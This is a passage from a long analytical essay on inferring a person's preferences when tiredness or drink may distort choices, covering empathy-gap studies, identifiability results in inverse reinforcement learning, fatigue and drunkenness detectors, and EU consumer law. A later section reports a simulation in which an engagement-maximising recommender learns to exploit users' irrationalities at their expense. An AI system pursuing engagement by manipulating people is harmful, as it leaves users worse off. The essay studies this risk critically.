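Crosby and colleagues suggest that their film may not have been arousing enough, since average arousal was about the middle of the scale. That is possible, but average arousal in Imhoff and Schmidt's first experiment was only 32 out of 100. The exclusions may matter more. Crosby and colleagues found that, among people who saw the erotic film, those who felt more aroused were more willing to coerce a partner. If easily aroused people are more willing to begin with, then removing them from the neutral group and removing people who are hard to arouse from the erotic group would create a difference between the groups even if the film had no effect.

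A recent retraction has drawn attention to some of Ariely's other work. In September 2026 *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, after other researchers failed to replicate one of its experiments. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* reports that Wertenbroch had requested the retraction in July. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), presents what they consider evidence of fraud in the data. In one group, 18 of the 20 people had the same three scores as someone else, according to Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*. Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and said the surviving records couldn't explain them. The retraction doesn't establish who, if anyone, altered the data.

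None of this concerns the arousal study itself, but it is a reason to judge the effect by independent experiments. Those suggest that arousal may change what people say they would do, though probably by much less than 20 points, and they don't show that people mispredict the change. The evidence for empathy gaps is stronger for food, where Fisher and Rangel's auctions agree with the Amsterdam snack experiment, and for purchases that depend on the weather. The results for smokers and heroin users also suggest empathy gaps, but each comes from a single experiment, and the one with heroin users was very small.

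### How far to trust the rested person

Because the errors about food were similar in both directions, Fisher and Rangel conclude that policymakers should take both kinds equally seriously. Helen can't claim to understand her other state any better in the morning than at midnight. Her rested self may still have a better claim to decide some things, because she pays more attention then or because she will live with the results.

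Her testimony is still useful if the designer allows for the bias. Take her usual 2.2-unit preferences, for long answers in the morning and short ones at midnight, and an α of 0.35, between the two values from Amsterdam. When the assistant asks her at breakfast what she will want at midnight, she predicts

0.65 × (−2.2) + 0.35 × 2.2 = −0.66

So she expects to prefer short answers slightly, when in fact she will prefer them strongly. A designer who knew α and her morning preference could work backward:

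(−0.66 − 0.35 × 2.2) / 0.65 = −2.2

He probably won't know α for tiredness, because none of these prediction experiments involved tired people. Values from 0.2 to 0.5 give a midnight preference for short answers of 1.4 to 3.5 units. Although the size is uncertain, the direction is clear, because projection bias pulls predictions toward what a person wants now. So when Helen predicts that she will want something different, the real difference is probably even larger.

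A prediction that matches Helen's present taste is much weaker evidence. If she had said at breakfast that she would prefer long answers at midnight by 0.3 units, the same correction, with an α of 0.35, would give a midnight preference for short answers of about 0.7 units. The assistant can apply this test at midnight too. If Helen says at 00:14 that she will want the full explanation in the morning, the assistant should believe her. If she says she will always want short answers, projection bias alone could have produced that prediction, and the assistant should ask again after she has slept.

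The same reasoning affects when Helen should set her shopping rule. Schilbach asks when to offer people commitment devices, since someone who signs up in a cold state may underestimate the temptation and then fail. At breakfast, Helen may think a 20-minute delay will be enough. She would judge that better at midnight, with the jacket already in her basket.

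## Whether data can separate a changed preference from a mistake

Suppose Helen cooks on 88% of evenings when she is rested and orders takeaway on 88% of evenings when she is tired. The designer of her dinner-planning assistant wants to know what it should suggest when she is tired. In the logistic model with β = 1, these rates correspond to a preference of 2 units for cooking when she is rested and 2 units for takeaway when she is tired. At least three explanations of her behavior fit these figures.

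A person who orders takeaway when she is tired may be making a mistake. Suppose home-cooked food is worth 3 units more to her than takeaway, and cooking always takes 1 unit of effort but seems to take 5 when she is tired. She would then be better off cooking every night.

Or cooking may really take 5 units of effort when she is tired, so that ordering is a sensible response.

Helen's mistake may instead be in her rested choices. In this case, she likes takeaway 1 unit better than her own food, and cooking takes 1 unit of effort whether she is rested or tired. But when she is rested, she acts on an ideal she doesn't really hold, that decent people cook for themselves. The ideal adds 4 units to the value she puts on cooking when she decides, but it doesn't improve her evening, so she would be better off with takeaway every night.

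| Account | Real advantage of cooking, rested | Error, rested | Real advantage of cooking, tired | Error, tired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tired mistake | +2 | 0 | +2 | −4 |
| Costlier effort | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Borrowed ideal | −2 | +4 | −2 | 0 |

In every row, the advantage and the error add up to +2 when she is rested and −2 when she is tired, so the accounts predict exactly the same dinners. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning that even an unlimited amount of this data couldn't distinguish between the accounts.

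### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into behavior. The planner contains all her habits, biases and errors. They assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function would produce that behavior.

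Any reward function can be paired with a planner that reproduces the observed behavior, because the planner can ignore the reward function and output that behavior directly. For example, Helen could want above all to eat cardboard, if her planner makes her cook or order regardless. An assistant also can't choose a plan that avoids large losses under every reward function. For any plan, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

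When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Given any pair that fits, one short instruction ("run the planner on the rewards") produces the behavior, so the program for the behavior can't be much longer than the program for the pair. And given the behavior, a few more lines produce absurd pairs. In one, Helen wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, she gets 1 unit for whatever she in fact does and always grabs the largest immediate reward. In a third, she loses 1 unit for whatever she does and always picks the worst option. So

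length of an absurd pair ≤ length of the behavior + a little ≤ length of the simplest pair + a little more

and the absurd pairs are always among the simplest.

A similar trick is to take a sensible pair, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse it again before using it. The behavior stays the same and the program is hardly longer, but Helen's preferences under the new pair are the opposite of those under the original.

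Assuming that the observer knows all her behavior strengthens the result, since real observers know less. The argument about simplicity also depends on a "reasonable" programming language, one that can briefly express steps like reversing a sign. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, but they would have to know the true pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. If they are wrong about that, the sensible pair is tied with the absurd ones, and simplicity still can't single it out.

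A designer can assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out the implausible account in which Helen always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and they think everyone relies on such assumptions when judging other people. But this assumption doesn't rule out any of the three accounts of the takeaway, because in each of them Helen chooses well at least some of the time. The designer can't use simplicity to choose between them either, since each account needs two numbers: +2 and −4, +2 and −2, or −2 and +4.

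The theorem covers only behavior, and other evidence may be better at separating a changed preference from a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in poker. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but someone who could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which she wanted.

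### Learning people's mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) later tested how much a few added assumptions help. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, they trained a neural network to learn both the planner and the rewards from the behavior of 12 kinds of simulated people looking for rewards on a grid. Some of these people were short-sighted, for example, and some were overconfident. To get around the theorem, the researchers either gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks or started it off as a near-perfect planner. Acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 90% of the maximum with the first method and 86% with the second, compared with 80% when they assumed that people were rational apart from random noise.

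They also tried leaving out the near-perfect start. The network's accuracy at predicting what a perfectly rational person would do on new grids rose from 64% to 72%, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. So a designer can't judge a model of Helen's preferences by how well it predicts her orders. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth, and a model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly 99% of the time.

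If the designer knows what kind of mistake a person makes, those mistakes can help reveal the person's preferences. In a driving simulation in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a driver who planned well ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much she valued speed. A driver who planned only a short way ahead and valued speed highly went off the road to overtake. An observer who knew how far ahead each driver planned could learn roughly half of what there was to know about the short-sighted driver's preferences, and almost nothing about the other driver's.

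Helen's tired evenings could be informative in the same way. Suppose she values her two favorite dishes 5 and 9 units more than takeaway. When she is rested, she cooks either one rather than order takeaway at least 98% of the time. When she is tired and the effort of cooking offsets 5 units of that value, she still cooks the second dish 98% of the time but the first only half the time. Her choices when tired therefore show that she values the two dishes differently.

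In simulations by Chan and colleagues, however, wrongly treating biased people as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring their behavior and keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often still better than assuming noise. This is encouraging if the designer knows that tiredness makes tasks seem to take more effort than they do, but that is the point in dispute. Chan and colleagues also point out that with real people, nobody has the true preferences to check the results against.

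Later papers disagree about how accurate the model of the person has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that tiny errors in the model, if chosen to do the most damage, can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. But under a condition called log-concavity, the average squared error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model. The condition roughly means that as an option's reward rises, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. Many of the biases they simulated seemed to satisfy it, so they concluded that better models of people are worth building.

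In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that this proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide. The proof therefore doesn't cover Helen's three accounts. In their own analysis, a wrong value of β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards, but an arbitrarily small error in the assumption about how much someone discounts the future can make the inferred rewards almost unrelated to the true ones.

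For example, a reward function might include 990 units when Helen buys groceries and −1,000 units the next day. These cancel out for someone who values tomorrow at 99% of today, so a learner that assumes Helen does can't detect them in her behavior and may include them by accident. If she actually values tomorrow at 98%, they are worth 990 − 980 = 10 units to her, and an assistant that acted on them would buy groceries far too often.

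This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might exclude it. Their reassuring result about β holds only if a single β applies to the whole record. As the earlier example with lists and tables showed, a β that varies with tiredness can reverse a ranking.

### What recent work adds

Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 makes these limits more precise. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no number of examples removes the bias that results when the person providing them is slightly mistaken about the goal. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) points out that several models of imperfect choice remain ambiguous even when the analyst has seen a choice from every possible menu, so offering Helen more kinds of dinner may not help either.

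In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result that fits the takeaway case closely. They model a user who learns from experience which options turn out well but may misperceive the outcomes. Suppose Helen's home-cooked dinners turn out well 80% of the time, but when she is tired she notices only half of the good ones. She then learns as if the rate were 40%. She would behave in exactly the same way if her dinners on tired evenings turned out well only 40% of the time and she noticed every good one. Someone who sees only her actions can do no better than guess which is true.

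An observer can sometimes break this kind of tie by intervening. If the observer makes an option fail several times in a row, an unbiased user will stop choosing it, while a user with confirmation bias will keep choosing it because she discounts evidence against what she already believes. But this test wouldn't work if Helen's bias is that she overlooks good dinners, because she would notice the failures as clearly as anyone. Few people would want an assistant to spoil their dinners on purpose to learn their preferences.

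A designer can narrow the possibilities by assuming a limit on how badly Helen chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows how limits of this kind rule out reward functions. If the designer assumes that Helen loses no more than 1 unit per dinner on average in either state, only the account with a larger penalty for effort remains. In the other two accounts, her usual choice in one of the states loses her 2 units, so her average loss in that state is about 1.8. But this result depends entirely on the limit, which is an assumption about how rational she is.

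*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes another method, which adjusts β for each response a rater gives, because discounting everything from a biased situation also discounts the responses that avoided the bias. Applied to dinners, this could mean giving full weight to the tired evenings when Helen cooks and less to those when she orders. That would also assume the answer, though less openly, by treating ordering as the mistake.

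Some questions can be answered even if the data can't separate a changed preference from a mistake. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) proves that economists can calculate how much a price rise hurts shoppers without knowing which products they considered, as long as the rise doesn't change what they consider. So even if cooking never occurs to Helen when she is tired, her orders could show how much a higher delivery fee would hurt her. This assumes that the preferences she shows among the meals she does consider are her real ones.

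### Evidence that could break the tie

In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen argued that choices alone can't reveal what people prefer, and that observers also need introspection and discussion. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies this argument to recommender systems. The table shows what each account of Helen predicts about four further kinds of evidence, assuming she foresees and remembers her tired evenings accurately.

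| Evidence | Tired mistake | Costlier effort | Borrowed ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She regrets the takeaway the next morning | Yes | No | Yes |
| She asks in advance for a block on delivery apps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Her answers about one future dinner depend on how tired she is when asked | Yes | No | Yes |
| When tired, she picks a home-cooked dish that only needs heating | Yes (95%) | Yes (95%) | Usually not (27%) |

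Regret, requests for a block and changed answers are all expected under both a tired mistake and a borrowed ideal, so collecting more of them can't separate the two. They are also weaker evidence than they seem against the explanation that cooking is harder when Helen is tired, because rested people tend to underestimate how a tired evening feels. She might regret the takeaway, ask for the block and change her answers even if cooking really is that hard. A "no" on any of these would be more informative, because underestimating the difficulty pushes her toward "yes".

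It is especially easy to read too much into a change of mind. Suppose Helen plans on Sunday to cook on Wednesday, knowing there is a 30% chance she will be exhausted. If cooking is worth 2 units on an ordinary evening and −2 when she is exhausted, her plan is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 units on average. Ordering takeaway if she is exhausted on Wednesday is then consistent with having planned to cook.

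*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) proves that, for a common type of preference, changes like this show inconsistency only if the later ranking is always the reverse of the earlier one. Helen would have to order takeaway every Wednesday, however the day had gone. The paper reports that reversals this stark are rare, but that inconsistency can be detected when people put a price on their preferences. For example, Helen could say on Sunday, and again each Wednesday, how much she would pay to have a home-cooked dinner instead of takeaway. If she is consistent and money is worth the same to her on both days, her Sunday price should equal the average of her Wednesday prices. A gap would show that she was inconsistent, but not which price was right.

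In experiments, many reversals have causes other than temptation. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) reports an experiment in which about half of the people who chose inconsistently over time showed no special preference for immediate money on any given day. *Choice reversal without temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015) also reports widespread reversals, along with a demand for flexibility. So people may change their minds because their circumstances or tastes have changed. If the designer treats Helen's regret as a correction, he lets her later preference override her earlier one, whatever state she is in when she looks back.

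Helen's request for a block may be weaker evidence than it seems, even though she gives something up to get it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered commitment contracts in an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. About half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often. Whether people took a contract had little to do with how inconsistent they were over time, and making them more aware of their inconsistency reduced their demand for contracts.

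The designer could run a similar check by offering Helen a block on delivery apps one week and a rule that commits her to takeaway another week. If she accepts both, he shouldn't infer much from either choice. Even if she accepts only the block, treating that as proof that her tired choices are mistakes gives her preferences when planning authority over her preferences when tired.

Removing the effort of cooking gives different information. Suppose Helen has portions of her own curry in the freezer, and eating one takes no more effort than answering the door for a takeaway delivery. Under the first two accounts, the curry is worth 3 units more to her than takeaway, so she should pick it 95% of the time when she is tired. If she cooked only to live up to an ideal, she should pick it 27% of the time. This test assumes that her choices when tired reflect her real taste in food, but it doesn't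 require her to judge effort accurately when tired.

We can't tell from the curry whether tiredness makes the effort seem greater than it is or really increases it. Either way, the curry suits Helen better than takeaway, so the assistant can suggest it. Effort works somewhat like a price here. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that varying prices can reveal which option is better for a person, but only if people behave as its model of imperfect attention describes.

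To find out whether tired Helen exaggerates the effort of cooking, the designer has to know how hard it turns out to be. On randomly chosen tired evenings, the assistant could offer her a small reward for cooking, ask how hard she expects it to be, and ask how hard it was when she sits down to eat. If she expects 5 units of effort, she was right if she later reports 5 and mistaken if she reports 1. The evenings have to be random because if she chose them, she would mostly cook when she was least tired. This test uses the effort she feels at the time as the measure of how hard cooking is for her.

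Asking the same question at random times solves a different problem, which is that Helen's usual record mixes her state with her circumstances. For example, the evenings when she is tired may also be the ones when she gets home after the shops close. If the assistant asks about next Thursday's dinner at random moments during the week, the dinner stays the same and only her state varies. That would show how much her state affects her answer, but averaging the answers would weight each state by the hours she spends in it.

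### What more data can settle

These tests could establish many of the facts, including how hard cooking is for Helen when she is tired and whether she predicts this correctly. Even brain measurements could help in principle. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, shows that such measurements can distinguish between two models of a decision that fit the same choices, if the models predict different brain signals. But Zhu argues that no measurement can determine which standard to use for what makes a person better off.

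Suppose cooking on a tired evening is exactly as hard as Helen expects, and she enjoys takeaway more. The next morning, though, she is ashamed if she ordered and proud if she cooked. One designer counts the pride as part of what cooking is worth to her. Another ignores it because she absorbed the ideal of cooking from her mother and never examined it. They agree on all the facts, so data from more dinners wouldn't settle their disagreement. They could ask Helen to think about where the ideal came from and see whether she keeps it. If she does, someone still has to judge how much comfort on a tired evening is worth giving up for it.

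## Whether an assistant should sense and use a person's state

The tests for Helen's dinners work only if the designer knows which evenings she is tired. Of the four views, only pooling can ignore her state. Even a standing instruction such as "don't let me shop when I've been drinking" works only if the assistant can tell when it applies. That information could come from Helen, the clock or a sensor.

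### Asking the user, or checking the clock

Helen can type "I'm tired." This is easy and reveals only what she wants to reveal, but how tired people say they are often differs from other measures. In *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* (Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues, 2024), 22 women slept no more than three hours a night for two nights. They felt sleepier on average, but some felt much the same and a few felt less sleepy. *Deep Learning-Based Fatigue Monitoring in Natural Environments* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation research in which 70% to 80% of pilots misreported their fatigue on rating scales, though pilots may have reasons to hide fatigue that Helen doesn't have.

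How much this matters depends on how the assistant uses the answer. To choose how much text to show her, it can rely on how tired she feels, which she knows best. But to decide how far to trust her comparison of two leases, the assistant needs an estimate of how much she is likely to overlook, and she may not be aware of that.

A clock needs no effort from her, but the hour stands in for many things besides tiredness. Unlike Helen, many people ask about different things at midnight. Suppose another user, Omar, wants short answers to 90% of his quick questions and 20% of his hard ones, whatever the hour. Quick questions make up 80% of what he asks at midnight and 30% of what he asks in the morning. The share of questions for which he wants a short answer is

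midnight: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%

morning: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%

A learner that treats midnight as a sign of tiredness would conclude that tiredness makes Omar want shorter answers, when it has no effect on the length he wants. It would then shorten its answers to his hard midnight questions, even though he would want the long version four times in five.

The time of day is also a misleading sign of tiredness for night-shift workers, who may have been awake for only five hours at midnight. It is more useful when the assistant doesn't treat it as a measure of tiredness. If Helen wants short answers at midnight, the assistant can give them then without knowing why, though the pattern may no longer hold if she changes jobs or travels to another time zone.

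### What sensors can detect

*Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of typing in daily life, followed 366 trainee doctors in the United States for two months. Wearables recorded their sleep, and their iPhones recorded how fast they typed but not what they wrote. Across 45,042 sessions, typing speed peaked about 7.5 hours after waking, at 0.1 standard deviations above the person's own average. After 15.3 hours awake, it had fallen to 0.1 standard deviations below that average. People also typed more slowly at night than during the day after a similar number of hours awake, so time of day and time awake each had an effect.

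A difference of 0.2 standard deviations reveals almost nothing about a single session. Even at the best hours, more than 40% of sessions were at least slightly slow, perhaps because a work email takes more thought than a text to a friend. If sessions were independent, an assistant would have to average about 164 sessions from the same state to tell the two periods apart 90% of the time, and the average doctor in the study produced 123 sessions in two months.

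Other researchers have built detectors that classify a person's state. Uche, Agu and colleagues (2025), in *DUI Detection From Gait Using a Multichannel 1DCNN-Attention-BiLSTM Framework*, used data from 121 people who drank alcohol and walked along a hospital corridor with a phone strapped to their waist. Their program classified five-second segments of movement as drunk or sober. Thoret and colleagues had the women read aloud from *The Count of Monte Cristo* before and after their short nights, and classified 15-second clips. Wang and colleagues gave 12 students and staff from a sports faculty a chest-worn heart monitor, took readings three times a day for two weeks, and sorted the readings into three levels of fatigue. The last column of the table gives the approximate score for always choosing the most common answer.

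| Signal | People | Setting | Accuracy | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking, drunk or sober (Uche and colleagues) | 121 | Hospital corridor | 93% | 78% |
| Voice, new speaker (Thoret and colleagues) | 22 | Laboratory | 56% | 50% |
| Voice, program trained on that speaker (Thoret and colleagues) | 22 | Laboratory | 86% | 50% |
| Heartbeat, three levels of fatigue (Wang and colleagues) | 12 | Daily life | 83% | 36% |

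The heartbeat result is the only one of these from daily life, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers cut each ten-minute recording into 20 pieces and divided the pieces at random between training and testing, so the program could do well by recognizing recordings it had partly been trained on. People also rested for 15 minutes before each reading, which Helen wouldn't do before asking for a recipe. They were usually fresh at eight in the morning and tired at six in the evening, so a program given only the time of day might also have scored well.

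That study used people's own ratings of physical fatigue as the correct answers. *Predicting subjective sleepiness during auditory cognitive testing using voice signaling analysis* also used self-reports, from 16 patients who took spoken memory tests outside the clinic. A detector trained this way learns to predict how people would rate themselves if asked.

The personal voice programs were also trained and tested on clips from the same readings. Thoret and colleagues checked whether the programs were detecting more than the differences between any two recordings. The programs could often tell apart two readings from the same state, but they were better at telling apart readings from before and after the short nights, so sleep loss accounts for part of their success. Sleep loss made some voices flatter and others more animated, which helps explain why the program was barely better than chance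 with a new speaker. Helen's assistant would need recordings of her after nights when she was known to have slept badly.

Detecting drunkenness from how someone walks has the best support, because the program was accurate with people who weren't in its training data. But it had trouble with people who were only slightly drunk, and Uche and colleagues warn that stress, injury and fatigue can also change how someone walks. The method also requires the person to be walking, so it can't help when Helen is typing in bed.

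Phones can gather other clues to drinking. *Measurement Properties of Smartphone Approaches* describes two attempts to detect drinking this way in daily life, one with 38 young adults over 28 days and one with 241 people on weekend nights. In a month-long study described in *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, heavy drinking was associated with the time of day and the day of the week, among other signs. A detector that relies on those two signs will be more likely to flag anyone who stays up late on a Saturday, including people who haven't been drinking.

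### How many alerts would be false

Suppose Helen's phone applies the walking detector once in each of 1,000 sessions, and she is drunk in 20 of them. In the corridor test, the detector caught 92% of the drunk samples and wrongly flagged 7% of the sober ones. At those rates, the results would be

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drunk | 18 | 2 |
| Sober | 69 | 911 |

Of the 87 alerts, 69 (79%) are false. In the corridor, only 18% of the alerts were false, because more than a fifth of the samples came from drunk people, whereas Helen is drunk much less often.

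Uche and colleagues suggest waiting for several drunk readings in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three would leave about 16 correct alerts and less than one false alert. But if a sore knee makes Helen look drunk for five seconds, it will probably make her look drunk for the next five.

False alerts also distort what the learner infers. Suppose Helen accepts the assistant's shopping suggestions 90% of the time when drunk and 50% when sober. In the flagged sessions, she accepts 0.21 × 90% + 0.79 × 50% = 58% of them, so the learner would greatly underestimate the effect of drinking. Her phone would also list 87 sessions as drunken when she was sober in 69 of them, and an employer or insurer who obtained the record might not know about the errors.

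### Allowing for tired annotators and experts

Researchers have designed two kinds of system that use fatigue to decide who should do a task. Mortágua's master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (2025), describes a system that ranks annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and gives each item to someone near the top. The items came from standard datasets, such as wine ratings and handwritten digits, but the annotators were simulated. Using mood and fatigue reduced labeling errors and slightly improved the model trained on the labels. Because the simulation assumed that mood and fatigue affect performance, the result shows what a company could gain from knowing them, but not whether it could detect them.

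*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different choice, whether a model or a human expert should classify an image. One of its simulated experts starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100%, then declines toward 70% as she classifies more images. If the model gets 80% of one type of image right, the expert should take those images early in the session and the model should take them later. The system has to plan ahead because each case it gives the expert affects her accuracy on later ones. The system outperformed methods that assume constant accuracy, whatever share of the work the expert had to do.

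This study also used real images but simulated the fatigue. If real experts' accuracy is as steady as the Swedish nurses' ratings were, the method offers little benefit. Still, it has a practical advantage because it only counts how many cases the expert has handled, without sensing the expert's state. A company that trains reward models could keep the same count for its raters and shuffle the work so that no type of comparison always comes at the end of a shift.

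Both systems treat fatigue as a source of errors on questions with known answers, so they don't help us decide whether Helen's tired choice of dinner was an error.

### The risk of exploitation

A system that knows when someone is easily tempted can use that knowledge against her. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get her to watch it to the end. Some features of a video, such as its genre, appeal to her preferences. Others, such as cliffhangers, exploit her irrationalities. The chance that she finishes it is

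exp(−a − b)

where a measures how far the video is from her preferences and b how far its tricks are from the ones that work on her. Watching is worth 10 − 100a to her, and doing something else is worth 0. The tricks affect what she watches but not what she gets out of it.

For example, a video with a = 0.05 and b = 0.70 is worth 5 units to her, and she has a 47% chance of finishing it. A video with a = 0.13 and b = 0.12 is worth −3 units, and she has a 78% chance of finishing it. A recommender that counts finished videos will choose the second video.

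The results are averages over 150 simulated users. A recommender given both users' preferences and their irrationalities got its videos watched about 77% of the time and left users with about −2.4 units. One that always chose the video closest to users' preferences got its videos watched only 46% of the time but left users with about +3 units. A recommender designed to maximize viewing but given only preferences did the least harm at first, and did more as it learned which tricks worked. One given only irrationalities did the most harm at first, and did somewhat less as it learned what people liked. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to have information about people's irrationalities than about their values.

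The size of the harm in the model depends on the assumption that users have something better to do, and the model doesn't include tiredness. A natural extension would be to assume that the tricks work better on tired users. A system that knew the user's state could then save tricks such as cliffhangers for when the user is tired.

One reply is that engagement-trained systems can do this already. In the same simulation, the recommender that started with no information about its users got under 40% of its videos watched at first, but its behavior, including the harm it caused, drifted toward that of the fully informed one. A real recommender with only timestamps and viewing histories could learn that autoplay works best after midnight, even without a variable for tiredness. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, attribute manipulative and addictive design to business models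 that depend on engagement, which fits this result.

Removing a fatigue sensor wouldn't make such a system safe, as the reply says, but the sensor still adds risk because a system that starts with the information can exploit a new user from the first day. Auditing is the one good use for the label, because without some record of who was tired, nobody can check whether a shopping assistant puts more pressure on tired people. A company could collect the label from a small group of volunteers for that purpose and keep it out of the recommender.

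### Legal limits in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort the person's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Tiredness and drunkenness are not among the listed vulnerabilities. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques might cover a system that waits until people are exhausted to sell them things, but it also requires actual or likely significant harm.

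The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban doesn't cover fatigue, because Recital 18, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from what counts as an emotion. Its example is systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. An employer could monitor how tired its raters are without breaking the emotion rule, though data protection law would still apply. Stress is harder to classify because it is partly physical and partly emotional.

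The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026, comes closer to Helen's case. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would extend the legal test of vulnerability to circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Severe drunkenness might qualify, but an ordinary late night probably wouldn't. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. The rules could then apply to a feed that keeps someone watching at 1 a.m. as well as to a shop.

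Some of these protections depend on what the company knows. The proposal would ban harmful personalized prices based on profiling if the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, but it wouldn't require sellers to process extra data to find out. This spares people some surveillance, but it may also favor a company that never labels anyone as drunk and lets its pricing algorithm learn patterns in drunk customers' behavior.

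*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the proposal and a companion bill on children's safety, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one of the measures, an off switch for addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. That is a serious problem for tired people, who are unlikely to look for a setting at midnight, although Helen could turn the feature off at breakfast. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

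### Designs that need no sensing

An assistant can prevent much of the harm by looking at what a request would do, without knowing what state Helen is in. For example, it can let preferences expire, as Helen's shopping rule already does. Suppose any new rule about all her answers lapses after a week unless she renews it. If she made the rule by mistake, she loses 2.2 units on each of seven mornings. Over a month, the renewal question prevents the loss on the other 23 mornings, about 51 units. If she loses 1 unit by being asked, the question is worth asking when more than about one such rule in fifty is a mistake.

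Expiry suits broad rules better than facts. Users shouldn't have to reconfirm a peanut allergy, and someone with forty stored preferences wouldn't want to be asked about each one every week. The assistant also shouldn't automatically renew a rule just because it has been used, since the assistant is the one using it.

For costly actions, the assistant can ask for confirmation. An immediate "Are you sure?" may help a tired person notice the word "nonrefundable" they had missed, but a drunk person who wants the flight will say yes. The overnight wait in Helen's shopping rule works for both.

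To compare this with sensing, suppose Helen tries to buy ten nonrefundable £200 flights over several years, one of them while drunk, and each overnight wait raises the fare by £5 on average. Holding all ten would cost her £50. With the walking detector, the assistant would hold about 1.5 of them, costing about £8, but an 8% chance of missing the drunken purchase would add an expected loss of up to £16. The detector would therefore save her about £26 if it works as well in her pocket as it did in the corridor, but her phone would have to monitor her walking for years. The case for sensing is much stronger when the decision can't wait until morning, such as when she is about to drive home.
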